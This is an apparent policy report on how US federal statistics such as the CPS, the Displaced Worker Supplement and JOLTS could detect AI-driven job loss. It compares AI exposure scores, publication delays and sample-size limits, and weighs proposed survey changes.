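# Building early-warning statistics for AI-driven job loss

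## What the statistic must detect and how jobs at risk are marked

An early-warning statistic for AI-driven job loss is a regularly published number that shows, soon and with a known margin of error, that AI is causing people to lose their jobs. The United States does not have one. Its agencies publish many employment statistics, including a monthly unemployment rate, weekly counts of people claiming unemployment benefits, and employment totals from payroll reports. But they designed most of these series decades ago for other purposes, and none reliably separates jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to a recession.

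Congress has asked for something better. A directive attached to the 2026 federal budget called on the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the agency behind most US employment figures, to track AI's effects on the economy, "including job loss, creation, and displacement", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). In spring 2026 nine senators from both parties, led by Senators Warner and Hawley, followed up with a letter to the Bureau, the Department of Labor and the Census Bureau. The letter pointed to three surveys as places to start:

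- the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate
- the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which asks employers each month about openings, hires, quits and layoffs
- the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows the same people for decades and takes on a new cohort in 2027

The senators suggested, for instance, that JOLTS collect the occupations and wages of workers whom employers hire and lose. But someone has to decide what the statistic should count before adding questions to a survey.

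### Layoffs, unreplaced leavers and hiring that never happens

The natural candidate for the statistic to detect is displacement, which means losing a job because the employer closed, moved, had too little work or abolished the position. Workers who quit or are fired for misconduct are not displaced. The reason behind the employer's decision does not matter. A company that shuts a call centre displaces its staff whether it does so because a chatbot now answers the phones or because its largest client left.

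AI can remove work without displacing anyone. If AI lets a firm with 100 support agents manage with 80, the firm can lay off 20 people. If about 20 agents leave in an ordinary year, it can instead stop replacing them and reach 80 a year later without layoffs. A growing firm that had planned to go from 100 agents to 120 can stay at 100. In all three cases there are 20 fewer jobs than there would have been without AI, but only the layoffs count as displacement.

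Layoffs leave the most traces in the data. A laid-off worker may appear in the CPS as unemployed, with a previous occupation and industry. If the worker applies for unemployment insurance (UI), the state-run benefit for eligible laid-off workers, the application adds to the weekly count of initial claims. A larger employer planning a plant closing or mass layoff must file a notice under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. JOLTS counts layoffs in its industry totals.

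Workers who leave and are not replaced are much harder to find. In JOLTS they would appear as more departures than hires, broken down by industry but not by occupation. Wage records, the quarterly reports in which employers tell the state what they paid each worker, would show fewer workers on a payroll but not whether the firm had meant to fill the empty posts. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, reviewed each federal source and concluded that no single one can reliably identify when firms are cutting jobs through attrition.

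Hiring that never happens leaves no record, so an analyst can only compare actual hiring with the hiring that seemed likely, using job postings, JOLTS openings, or the rate at which people start new jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at the AI developer Anthropic, used the rate of job starts in a 2026 study. Because the CPS interviews the same households repeatedly, they could count the 22- to 25-year-olds who reported a job they had not held the month before. The monthly share who started a job in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, while the share entering unexposed occupations held steady at around 2 percent. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate of starting exposed jobs was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a drop that was only just statistically significant.

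A warning statistic based on unemployment would have missed that drop, whatever its cause, because the unemployment rate of young workers in the exposed occupations stayed flat. The rate can stay flat in such cases because a graduate who never gets a first job has no previous occupation to record in the survey, and may go back to school and leave the labour force.

Anthropic made unemployment its main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and lacks one, whereas a fall in postings for one role may be offset by openings in a related one. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. Displacement has the same advantage, since each displaced worker has lost a job. But if employers adjust mostly by not hiring, a displacement series will rise late or not at all. It seems better to publish hiring and displacement series side by side than to add them together, because they measure different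 harms to different people, and a programme for laid-off workers can do little for someone who was never hired.

### Three waits

Detection delay is the time between a job loss and when published data show it with acceptable certainty. It is the sum of three waits, and a source can be quick on one but very slow on another.

Someone first has to record the loss. This takes days or weeks when a worker files for UI promptly, though many unemployed people never file. With a WARN notice, the employer reports the layoff before it happens. The Displaced Worker Supplement, a set of extra CPS questions about jobs lost in the previous three years, is much slower. The Census Bureau asks these questions only every second January, so a job lost in the February after one round goes unrecorded there for almost two years.

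Publication adds a second delay. The Census Bureau's Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD) programme combines the states' wage records to link workers to employers over time, and Beech puts its lag at four to six months. If a firm lays off a worker in mid-February, the worker still has earnings from that firm in the first quarter, so the first quarter without them is the second, which ends on 30 June. With a lag of four to six months, the loss becomes visible between the end of October and the end of December.

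The remaining wait, which can be the longest, is for the signal to stand out from noise. Unemployment rates for groups of occupations vary from month to month because the CPS is a sample and because the economy is always changing. Anthropic roughly estimates that its comparison of the most exposed quarter of workers with the unexposed could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point. A quarter of US workers is over 40 million people, so one point is roughly 400,000 people. The comparison could miss losses well below that for a long time.

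In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) re-ran that comparison on more than three years of monthly CPS data. They found that the unemployment gap between exposed and unexposed workers had widened by 0.21 percentage points. The interval ran from −0.15 to +0.58, so the data were compatible with anything from a slight improvement for exposed workers to a deterioration of more than half a point.

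The table lists the main US sources. The frequencies come from Beech, and so do the lags for wage records and the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics. The other lags are based on the agencies' usual release schedules.

| Source | Frequency | Publication lag | Records occupation? | Records reason for job loss? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPS | Monthly | About three weeks after the survey week | Yes | Partly: separates people who lost jobs from people who quit |
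| Displaced Worker Supplement | Every second January | About seven months | Yes | Yes: closing or move, too little work, position abolished |
| JOLTS | Monthly | About five weeks after the month ends | No | Only quit, layoff or discharge, or other |
| UI initial claims | Weekly | Under a week | Not in the weekly totals | Not in the weekly totals |
| Wage records, through LEHD | Quarterly | Four to six months | No, though some states now collect job titles | No |
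| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, an employer survey | Yearly | About six months | Yes | No |
| WARN notices | As employers file them | Varies by state; the notice precedes the layoff | Rarely in published lists | Closing or mass layoff, and little more in most states |
| National Labor Exchange job postings | Daily | Almost none | Yes, from the job title | Does not apply |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, on firms' AI use | Every two weeks | Weeks | No | Does not apply |

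Only the Displaced Worker Supplement gives both the occupation and a usable reason for the loss, but it is the slowest source in the table to record one. Its reasons are categories like "position abolished" and do not include AI.

### Exposure, adoption and effect

No source in the table records AI as the reason for a job loss, so analysts look for its effect indirectly, by marking some occupations as more exposed to AI than others and watching whether those occupations do worse. An occupation's AI exposure score measures how much of its work AI could do (potential exposure) or is seen doing in usage data (observed exposure). Readers regularly mistake these scores for measures of AI adoption, which is the actual use of AI by a firm or worker, or of AI's effect on jobs, which is the difference between actual employment and what employment would have been without AI.

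A task can be exposed to AI without any observed adoption. Authorising drug refills for a pharmacy has the top rating on the best-known measure of AI's potential, and a language model could plausibly speed it up, but Anthropic had not observed anyone using its Claude models for it. Legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks can all hold back feasible uses. Use also varies widely between occupations. The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* compared US use of the Claude chatbot in August 2025 with the size of each workforce. Writers' tasks had 12 times their proportionate share of use, and lawyers' tasks had 0.7 times. The figure was 5.5 for college and university teachers and 0.3 for school teachers.

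Adoption also comes in degrees, which the official measure does not capture. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a Census Bureau survey of firms, asks only whether a firm uses AI. A firm where one accountant tidies emails with a chatbot gives the same answer as a firm that has handed its whole claims desk to software. Surveys of workers' time are more informative. Meng and Chen cite figures from Bick and colleagues for late 2024 to mid-2026, when employed adults used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working time and estimated that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. If these figures are right, adoption was real but still limited, and we would not expect employment totals to conceal an enormous effect.

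Heavy AI adoption does not necessarily lead to job loss either, and jobs can disappear for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of telephone operators will fall by nearly 28 percent from 2025 to 2035. The Bureau attributes this to automated phone systems, according to TechInformed, a technology trade publication. It expects the number of data entry keyers to fall by 26 percent over the same period because of a mixture of AI, machine learning, mobile data capture and optical character recognition. A statistic that counted every lost data entry job as an AI loss would overstate AI's effect by an unknown amount.

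An early-warning statistic needs measurements of exposure, adoption and job losses. Exposure is used to choose which occupations to watch, and adoption shows whether people in them use AI. If they do, a gap in job losses is worth reading as a possible effect of AI. If losses rise in exposed occupations where hardly anyone uses AI, the cause is probably something else. This check is currently difficult to run. Beech points out that the Census Bureau holds both the survey of firms' AI use and the linked wage records but has not joined them.

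### How the scores work

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, the Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in about 900 occupations. It is a weak foundation for tracking a fast-moving technology. Beech notes that O*NET revises each occupation infrequently, from an average of only 71 observations, and that some of its data go back to 2006. Even a recent score may therefore rest on an outdated description of the job.

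Most later work builds on the potential score that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. For each task, they asked whether a large language model could at least double a worker's speed. A task scores 1 if the model alone is enough, 0.5 if the speedup also requires software built on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. The average across an occupation's tasks is its score, called beta. A variant called gamma gives tasks that need the added software a 1 instead of 0.5.

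Beta is popular because it is simple and covers nearly every occupation. But it measures speed, and a typist who works twice as fast may keep the job, lose it or get twice the work. Its ratings also describe language models as they stood in early 2023, several generations ago. Redoing them with newer models may not help, because the results depend on which model does the rating. Michelle Yin of Northwestern University described this problem in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026). Yin and co-authors had four AI models rate identical task descriptions: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. The share of occupations rated as having high direct exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent, depending on the model. When the team linked the ratings to local employment data, higher exposure predicted job losses under one model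 and job gains under another, which makes a single potential score a poor basis for an alarm.

Anthropic's observed exposure measure is an attempt to replace some of the judgement with data on how people use AI. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and Claude's traffic contains enough work-related use of it. Automated use, where the model carries out the task, gets full weight, while augmentative use, where a person works through the task with the model's help, gets half. An occupation's score is the average over all its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

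For example, workers in an occupation might spend 40 percent of their time on a task they hand over entirely to Claude, 30 percent on a task they do with Claude, and 30 percent on a task that never appears in the traffic. The occupation's observed exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.55. If a language model on its own could speed up all three tasks, the occupation's beta would be 1. Meng and Chen stress that the observed exposure score measures which tasks AI touches and how, not hours, so 0.55 does not mean that AI takes up 55 percent of the working day.

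The two scores can differ widely. In computer and mathematical occupations, beta covers 94 percent of tasks, while observed exposure covers 33 percent. Observed exposure is zero for 30 percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, because their tasks appeared too rarely to pass the threshold.

Observed exposure is probably the better guide to where job losses would begin, because a use of AI that nobody has adopted cannot put anyone out of work. But Claude users are not representative of the workforce, and an occupation whose workers prefer a competitor's product will look safer than it is. The score also changes with usage, so a statistic that re-sorted occupations with every update would compare different groups of people over time.

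As a partial validation, Anthropic found that each 10-point increase in observed exposure was associated with a Bureau of Labor Statistics growth projection 0.6 percentage points lower, while beta alone showed no such relation. The relation is slight, and it tests one forecast against another. The two may not be fully independent, because the Bureau's staff use estimates of AI exposure to choose which occupations to research first, as its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains.

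On 27 August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual *Employment Projections* (2026) introduced the Bureau's own product for comparing occupations by their theoretical and observed exposure to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) draw on five outside sources. Three are theoretical and compare AI's capabilities with an occupation's tasks or abilities. The other two use observed activity, one from Claude and one from Microsoft's Copilot. *Working with AI*, by Tomlinson, Jaffe, Wang and colleagues (2025), had already built such a score from 200,000 Copilot conversations, based on which work activities came up, how well the AI performed them and how much of each activity it could cover. The Bureau sorts occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure, with 206 in the top category.

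The advantages of an official list are that no AI company owns it, it does not depend on a single rater, and every state can use it. California's Employment Development Department responded that it was working to combine its own employment data with measures like these. But the categories are relative, so the list can show which workers to watch and cannot show that exposure is rising. If AI became twice as capable across the board, the ranking of occupations might not change. According to TechInformed, the Bureau also warns that the categories do not distinguish automation from augmentation, a distinction that observed exposure is meant to draw, and that they should not be read as forecasts of employment or worker replacement.

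### Customer service representatives on each scale

Customer service is a useful test case because it employs many people and nearly everyone expects AI to change it. It gets 1.0, the maximum, on the gamma version of the score by Eloundou and colleagues, which puts it at the 95th percentile of occupations according to Singulariki, an unofficial website that compiles published scores. A gamma of 1.0 means that a language model, with or without extra software, could speed up every listed task. Gamma doesn't show how many of those tasks need the extra software, so beta could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

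The occupation ranks second in observed exposure, between computer programmers at 75 percent and data entry keyers at 67 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics rates it very high. The scores so far agree on the ranking but differ on how much of the job is exposed, from all of it for potential exposure to roughly 70 percent for observed exposure.

An older score by Felten and colleagues, based on the abilities a job requires rather than its tasks, ranks customer service representatives lower than the other scores do. Singulariki lists them at the 72nd percentile on this score. Studies often define the exposed group as the top quarter, so the occupation can be in the group on one score and outside it on another. The Bureau's projected decline of 5 percent, or 141,800 jobs, implies that more than 2.5 million people do this work. Moving that many workers into or out of the exposed group could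 change what the statistic shows.

The Bureau's "very high" category has the opposite weakness, because it groups customer service representatives with web developers, whose numbers the Bureau expects to grow by nearly 4 percent over the same decade. If call centres cut staff while web studios hired, the category's average could stay level.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that results can be sensitive to the choice of AI measure, and that exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, such as over-hiring during the pandemic. Yin advises reporting the range of plausible estimates across measures instead of a single number. For an early-warning statistic, that would mean fixing several lists of exposed occupations before looking at any outcomes, and publishing the result for each list every time. If job losses rose on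 only one list, the first explanation to check would be the choice of occupations on it.

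## Household surveys and the Displaced Worker Supplement

A list of exposed occupations is useful only alongside data on which occupations people are losing jobs in. In the United States, most of that data comes from household interviews for the monthly Current Population Survey (CPS) and its Displaced Worker Supplement, which runs every two years.

### The monthly questions

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CPS Response Rates*, Census Bureau interviewers try to reach about 60,000 eligible households a month. They interview each household monthly for four months, stop for eight months, then interview it monthly for four more. The first interview is usually in person, and most of the others are by phone. Interviewers ask whether each household member aged 15 or over worked or looked for work during a single week, usually the one including the 12th of the month. The results come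 out early the next month.

The CPS also sorts unemployed people by how they became unemployed. In April 2026, 1.9 million of the 6.8 million unemployed had permanently lost their jobs, according to Multi-Housing News' *2026 Employment Update* (2026). The others were on temporary layoff, had finished temporary jobs, had quit, or were entering or re-entering the labour force.

The count of permanent job losers is the nearest thing to a monthly displacement figure. But it includes people fired for misconduct, and people drop out of it as soon as they find work or stop looking. Of the long-tenured workers displaced in 2023–2025, 18 percent were unemployed in January 2026. The rest had a new job or had left the labour force, so that month's unemployment count did not include them.

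### Which lost jobs count

The supplement captures those people because it asks about the past. Its first question asks everyone aged 20 or over whether they lost or left a job in the last three calendar years because their employer closed or moved, abolished their position or shift, or had insufficient work, or for another similar reason.

If the answer is yes, the interviewer asks for the specific reason. The Bureau counts the first three options as displacement, but not the remaining ones, which are the end of a seasonal job, the failure of the person's own business, and "some other reason".

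The interviewer then asks displaced workers how long they had worked for the employer, the year they lost the job, its occupation, industry and pay, and whether it came with health insurance. The interviewer also asks whether they had notice, how long they went without work, whether they received unemployment benefits and used them up, and whether they moved house to find work. Those with a new job also report their current earnings. The questions take about two minutes per household, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for Displaced Worker Supplement to the Current Population Survey*. The Bureau adds that few other sources on displacement exist, especially since its Mass Layoff Statistics programme ended in 2013.

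A job lost to AI could fall under several of these categories. Suppose a company's chatbot takes over half of its customer calls and the company lets 20 agents go. One agent might say that the company abolished the position, while another might say that there was too little work. A third, told only of "restructuring", might choose "some other reason" and not be counted as displaced. Usually one person answers for the whole household, and a parent or flatmate may know even less about why the job ended.

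The definition also excludes self-employed people. A freelance translator who loses all her clients to machine translation is not counted as a displaced worker.

### The January 2026 results

The headline figure is for long-tenured displaced workers, who had held the lost job for at least three years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports 3.3 million of them for 2023–2025, 746,000 more than for 2021–2023. Another 4.1 million people lost jobs they had held for less than three years, bringing the total to 7.4 million.

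The 29 percent rise in displacement between 2021–2023 and 2023–2025 is not clear evidence of AI-driven job loss, even though AI was spreading through offices at the time, because it started from a low base. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024) reported a fall of 1.0 million from 2019–2021 to 2021–2023, so displacement in 2023–2025 was still below its level in the period that included the pandemic layoffs. Both of the latest rounds also cover 2023. The increase therefore reflects the difference between 2024–2025 and 2021–2022, when employers were short of workers and unusually reluctant to let them go.

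The occupations of displaced workers are not clear evidence of job loss from AI either. The table compares the new figures with those in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job and employment status* (2024). The last column roughly estimates how many respondents in the 2026 sample each figure is based on, assuming each respondent represents 3,500 people.

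| Occupation of lost job | Displaced 2021–2023 | Displaced 2023–2025 | Approximate sampled cases, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Management, business and financial | 604,000 | 916,000 | 260 |
| Professional | 494,000 | 629,000 | 180 |
| Production | 149,000 | 352,000 | 100 |
| Office and administrative support | 330,000 | 316,000 | 90 |
| Service | 323,000 | 302,000 | 85 |
| Transportation and material moving | 144,000 | 213,000 | 60 |
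| Sales | 278,000 | 211,000 | 60 |
| Construction and extraction | 115,000 | 188,000 | 55 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 95,000 | 134,000 | 40 |
| All occupations | 2,578,000 | 3,324,000 | 950 |

Office and administrative support includes customer service representatives and data entry keyers, two of the three occupations with the highest observed exposure. If AI had caused most of the rise in displacement, this group should have had one of the larger increases, but its displacement fell slightly. Displacement more than doubled among production workers, most of whose tasks a language model cannot do. The increase among managers and business and financial staff is more consistent with job loss from AI, but it is also consistent with ordinary corporate cost-cutting.

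Manufacturing lost the most long-tenured workers (642,000, up 215,000), followed by professional and business services (524,000). Retail lost 345,000, financial activities 286,000, and the information industry, which includes software publishing and telecommunications, 108,000.

By January 2026, 66.1 percent of long-tenured displaced workers had a new job, about the same as two years earlier. The share was 73 percent for people aged 25 to 54 but only 57 percent for those aged 55 to 64. Among workers who went from one full-time job to another and reported their earnings, 49 percent earned at least as much as in their old job, down from 62 percent in the previous round. More than a quarter had taken a pay cut of 20 percent or more. The reemployment rate alone would not have shown that pay had worsened.

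The long-tenured figure is a poor headline for an AI early-warning series because it leaves out almost everyone at the start of a career. Only 54,000 of the 3.3 million long-tenured displaced workers were aged 20 to 24. Without the three-year rule, the number in that age group is 593,000. Since Anthropic's study found the drop in job starts among workers aged 22 to 25, an AI series should at least give equal prominence to the figure for all displaced workers.

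### The delay in dates

Interviewers asked the latest supplement's questions between 18 and 26 January 2026, and the Bureau published the results on 27 August. A job lost in December 2025 therefore took eight months to appear in the figures, which is the shortest delay possible with the supplement.

The same release also covered jobs lost in January 2023, 43 months earlier. The January 2024 survey had already covered those losses, and the Bureau published its results in August 2024, 19 months after they happened. Jobs lost just after a survey window closes take the longest to first appear in the statistics. A job lost in January 2024 was first covered by the January 2026 survey and appeared in the published figures after 31 months. A worker laid off in February 2026 will first be asked about it in January 2028. If the Bureau keeps to its August schedule, that loss will enter the published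 figures 30 months after it happened.

If job losses occur evenly over the two years, the average wait from job loss to publication is nearly 20 months. AI models go through several generations in that time. The August 2028 release will include layoffs that employers made in early 2026 with the AI tools available then.

The interviews account for little of this delay, since results from the main CPS questions come out within weeks.

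### Roughly a thousand people

Each month the Census Bureau samples about 69,000 of the country's 132 million households. About 60,000 are eligible, and interviewers complete interviews with about 40,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement*. Each interviewed household therefore represents about 3,300 households. Each respondent represents about 3,500 people, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). At that ratio, 3.3 million long-tenured displaced workers correspond to about 950 people in the sample.

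That is enough for a national total. If each case were an independent draw, the standard error of a count of 950 would be its square root, about 31. The Bureau uses a 90 percent confidence level, or 1.6 standard errors, which gives a margin of about 49 cases, or 170,000 people. The true margin is probably wider because the CPS samples households in clusters, but the rise of 746,000 is too large to be explained by sampling error.

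The margin is much larger for a single industry. The 108,000 workers displaced from the information industry correspond to about 31 people in the sample, and the same calculation gives a margin of about 31,000 workers either way, nearly 30 percent of the estimate. The 78,000 displaced from the insurance industry correspond to about 22 people. The Bureau does not publish percentages for groups smaller than 75,000, so insurance is just above the cutoff and telecommunications, with 25,000 displaced, is well below it.

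The published tables have no separate row for customer service representatives. About 2.8 million people do this work, a little under 2 percent of US workers. If they lost long-held jobs at the national rate, the sample would include about 17 who had lost such jobs. Counting displaced representatives of any tenure would raise that to just under 40, spread over three years of job losses. About a dozen of those might have lost their jobs in the most recent year, which matters most for a warning.

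Samples this small can produce large swings in percentages. Among displaced transportation and material moving workers, the share who had left the labour force rose from 6 percent in January 2024 to 22 percent in January 2026. In the sample, that was a rise from about 3 people to about 13. The rise is statistically significant by the Bureau's tests, but 13 people are too few to support a detailed description of who left the labour force.

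In the 2026 tables, the share of displaced office and administrative support workers who were still unemployed rose from 17.0 to 29.5 percent. People worried about AI may read more into this increase than into any other figure in the tables, but each round sampled only around 90 of these workers. The increase could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to about 23 points, and clustering would widen that range further. The share is worth checking again in the next round, which is not until 2028.

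### Households that do not answer

In January 2024, 30.6 percent of eligible households did not complete the basic CPS interview. In the households that did, 8.3 percent of people did not answer the supplement. The Bureau warns against combining the two rates, because one is a share of households and the other a share of people, and households that do not respond may be smaller than those that do.

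The survey response rate has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s over 15 years. It reached 64 percent in November 2025, the lowest in recent history, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* That followed a government shutdown during which nobody collected the October survey. The Atlanta Fed's *More Than Missing Data* (2026) adds that households seem to have become less willing to respond after the shutdown, and that the missing October data rule out year-on-year comparisons for both October 2025 and October 2026.

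One effect is more noise. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago. Back then, a one-month change of 0.18 percentage points in the unemployment rate was statistically significant. The Bureau now needs two months of data to be equally sure of a change that size, which delays any early warning.

Nonresponse can also bias the results if the people who refuse differ from those who answer. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that agency studies have found only limited effects on the accuracy of the household survey so far. This is reassuring about the unemployment rate but weaker evidence about displaced workers, a small group whose members may have moved or may not want to discuss a layoff with a government interviewer.

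### More frequent rounds and a question about AI

The January 2026 supplement used the same questionnaire as in 2024, which has no question about AI, and the Bureau plans to use it again in January 2028. When the Bureau invited public comments on this plan in July 2025, it received none. About six weeks later, dozens of economists and policy experts, including Daron Acemoglu, Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer* (2025), asking the Labor Department for a CPS supplement on AI, a larger sample and better response rates.

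There is still time to add questions about AI to the 2028 form. PolicyRisk's *Proposed Revision of Information Collection* (2026) reports that the Labor Department published notice of new questions for another CPS supplement, on contingent and gig work, on 10 February 2026, about five months before the July survey. If the 2028 displacement questions stay unchanged, the present schedule would not produce any answers about AI until January 2030.

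The simplest fix is to run the supplement every year. The 2026 round cost about $1 million, so annual rounds would add roughly that much every second year. The average wait would drop from nearly 20 months to between 13 and 14. The Bureau justifies the two-year interval by saying that training programmes need timely information, which seems an equally good argument for an annual supplement.

An annual schedule would not add a round until January 2029, unless the agencies used a different month, because January 2027 is too soon and January 2028 already has a round. It would also add fewer new people than it appears to, because under the CPS rotation about half the households interviewed in one January are due for another interview the next January. Analysts could use these repeat interviews to check whether people report the same job loss in the same way a year later.

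Faster publication may be the better option. If the Bureau released a short preliminary table in March, every wait would be five months shorter, with no additional interviews. Combined with annual rounds, this would bring the average wait below nine months. The later release could still contain the full tables.

Adding AI to the list of reasons for job loss is harder to get right because workers often don't know why their employer cut their job. Someone whose employer automated the work after they left would have no reason to mention AI. Others may blame AI for a cut that came from a lost contract because they have read a month of headlines about AI layoffs, so the count could rise with news coverage even if nothing had changed in workplaces. Sampling error would be tolerable for a national total. If one displaced worker in 20 named AI, the sample would contain about 106 such people, representing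 370,000 workers with a margin of error of nearly 60,000.

Asking workers what they saw would probably work better. The survey could ask whether, before the job ended, the employer had started using AI for tasks the worker used to do, and whether the worker had to train or check such a system. The answers would not prove that AI caused the loss, but they would depend less on guesses about the employer's motives. These questions would also go to people who lost jobs, unlike many of the proposed AI questions.

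### Asking workers whether they use AI

The Foundation for American Innovation has drafted three questions for the monthly CPS about whether a person used generative AI for work in the past month, how often they used it, and whether their employer provides the tools. Because the same interviews would cover AI use and employment, analysts could see which occupations use AI and then follow individual users and non-users for up to 16 months, instead of guessing at adoption from exposure scores.

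A worker can lose a job to AI without having used it. A call-centre agent whose calls are moved to a chatbot might truthfully report no AI use every month until the layoff. If an employer keeps the staff who use AI and lets the others go, measured use in the occupation rises partly because the non-users have left. Monthly questions about AI use would therefore be good for finding where AI has come into use, but much less useful for counting the jobs it has eliminated.

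The Foundation also proposes an annual CPS supplement on AI. The draft covers time spent using AI, time saved, employers' rules and reasons for not using it. One question asks whether generative AI has changed the size of the respondent's immediate team in the last six months. This question is the closest to measuring job loss, and it could pick up posts that employers leave empty, which the displacement questions miss. However, the draft limits this question to employed people who use AI at work. That would leave out people who had already lost their jobs, and colleagues who don't use AI but can see that posts are unfilled. Several members of the same team could also report the same cut, so adding up the answers would not give the number of jobs lost.

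The Foundation suggests adding questions on AI use, employers' attitudes and changes in tasks to the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, starting with the new cohort's first round in 2027. Over a decade or more, the answers could show how early use of AI relates to later careers. They would come too late for an early warning, and the cohort has no mid-career workers who could lose long-held jobs.

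In the federal plan nearest to starting, the Bureau of Labor Statistics wants to add AI questions to a different survey, the American Time Use Survey, for two years from January 2027. That survey asks people to account for a full day, activity by activity. According to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026), the Bureau hopes to learn whether people have used AI tools, for which tasks, how use differs between demographic and occupational groups, and how it relates to time spent on work, housework, education and leisure. In July 2026 the Bureau still needed clearance from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The Bureau's *Proposed Information Collection; ATUS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Questions* (2026) set a comment period that ran until 8 September.

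The diary could improve on yes-or-no measures of adoption because it would show AI use within a whole working day. The planned topics do not include job loss, though, so the results would help interpret a displacement series but could not replace one.

### The price of a larger sample

More interviews would improve all of these measures. The number of eligible CPS households is the same as in 1981, but the population the survey covers has grown by 61 percent. In their letter, the economists asked for an increase so that policymakers could spot trends quickly, and gave the example of AI causing massive job losses among retail workers over fifty. Such losses would be hard to spot with the current supplement, because its estimate of 345,000 displaced retail workers is based on about 100 sampled people. If their ages match those of other displaced workers, only about 32 of them are 55 or older.

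In April 2026 the Office of Senator Kelly's *LHHS Dear Colleague AI Data Collection Letter* (2026) requested $10 million to enlarge the CPS sample. The Bureau's modernisation plan puts the cost of a parallel survey with 40,000 eligible households, including the associated work on an online questionnaire, at $60 million a year. Using that cost per household as a rough guide, $10 million would add fewer than 7,000 households to the existing 60,000. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an 11 percent larger sample would reduce it by about 5 percent. The Bureau could perhaps add households more cheaply to an existing survey, but even doubling the sample would reduce the error by only 29 percent and raise the estimated number of long-tenured displaced customer service representatives in the sample from 17 to 34.

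Larger samples are an expensive way to learn about single occupations. They make more sense for broad groups, such as the quarter of workers most exposed to AI, and for the monthly figures that all CPS users need.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau want to let households answer the CPS online, which could slow the fall in response and hold down costs. But people may answer a question differently on a screen than when an interviewer asks it. If the agencies switched without running both versions side by side, analysts could mistake a jump in unemployment caused by the new form for an effect of AI. The agencies plan to compare the parallel survey with the current one for about 18 months, then add the parallel sample to the official one. According to GAO, they aim to introduce online response in 2027, but officials say funding constraints may delay full implementation.

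## JOLTS, employer surveys and job postings

An employer knows about a layoff before any interviewer can reach the worker, and knows which jobs it has left unfilled. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) is the main US source of this information.

### What JOLTS counts as a layoff

Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of workplaces how many people were on the payroll, how many jobs were open on the last business day, and how many people joined or left. Employers classify each departure as a quit, a layoff or discharge, or another separation such as a retirement. The form takes about 10 minutes to complete, according to the bureau's methods statement, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*.

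"Layoffs and discharges" is a wider category than displacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* defines it to also include people fired for misconduct, seasonal workers whose season has ended, and people sent home for more than a week whom the employer may call back.

The survey assigns agency and contract staff to the company that employs them, wherever they work. If a bank replaces an outside call centre with a chatbot, the call-centre company reports the layoffs, probably under a different industry, and the bank reports none.

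### The sample and the adjustments

The survey samples about 21,000 establishments, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' technical note, updated in June 2026. The Bureau has enlarged the sample since 2018, when an earlier version of its methods statement, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, gave 16,500. Beech's figure of roughly 16,000 is close to the earlier one.

In April 2022 the Bureau had usable answers from only 7,338 of the 20,353 workplaces in the sample. The response rate was 37 percent after excluding workplaces that had closed, or 45 percent when weighted. The Foundation for American Innovation estimated in June 2026 that 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month, so the unweighted rate has probably not changed much. Reuters' *US Job Openings Drop in June, Hiring Increases* (2026) notes that some economists treat JOLTS with caution because of its low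 response rate. The Bureau began adding response rates to its public database in March 2026, which makes the problem easier to follow (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *JOLTS response rates have been added to the online public database*, 2026).

The information industry, one of the first places people would look for an effect of AI, had the lowest response rate in 2022, with only 228 of 989 sampled workplaces answering. The Bureau also found that workplaces tend not to report when they are going out of business, which by definition displaces their workers.

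The Bureau adjusts for these gaps by giving more weight to the workplaces that answered, scaling the results to match total employment in its much larger payroll survey, and using a model to add hires and separations at new and short-lived businesses.

The Bureau then adjusts hires and separations so that their difference matches the change in employment in the payroll survey. In the Bureau's example, JOLTS data show 40 hires and 60 separations, a net loss of 20 jobs, while the payroll survey shows a loss of 25. The Bureau divides the gap of 5 between hires and separations in proportion to their size, lowering hires to 38 and raising separations to 63. Part of any change in JOLTS hires or separations can therefore come from the payroll survey.

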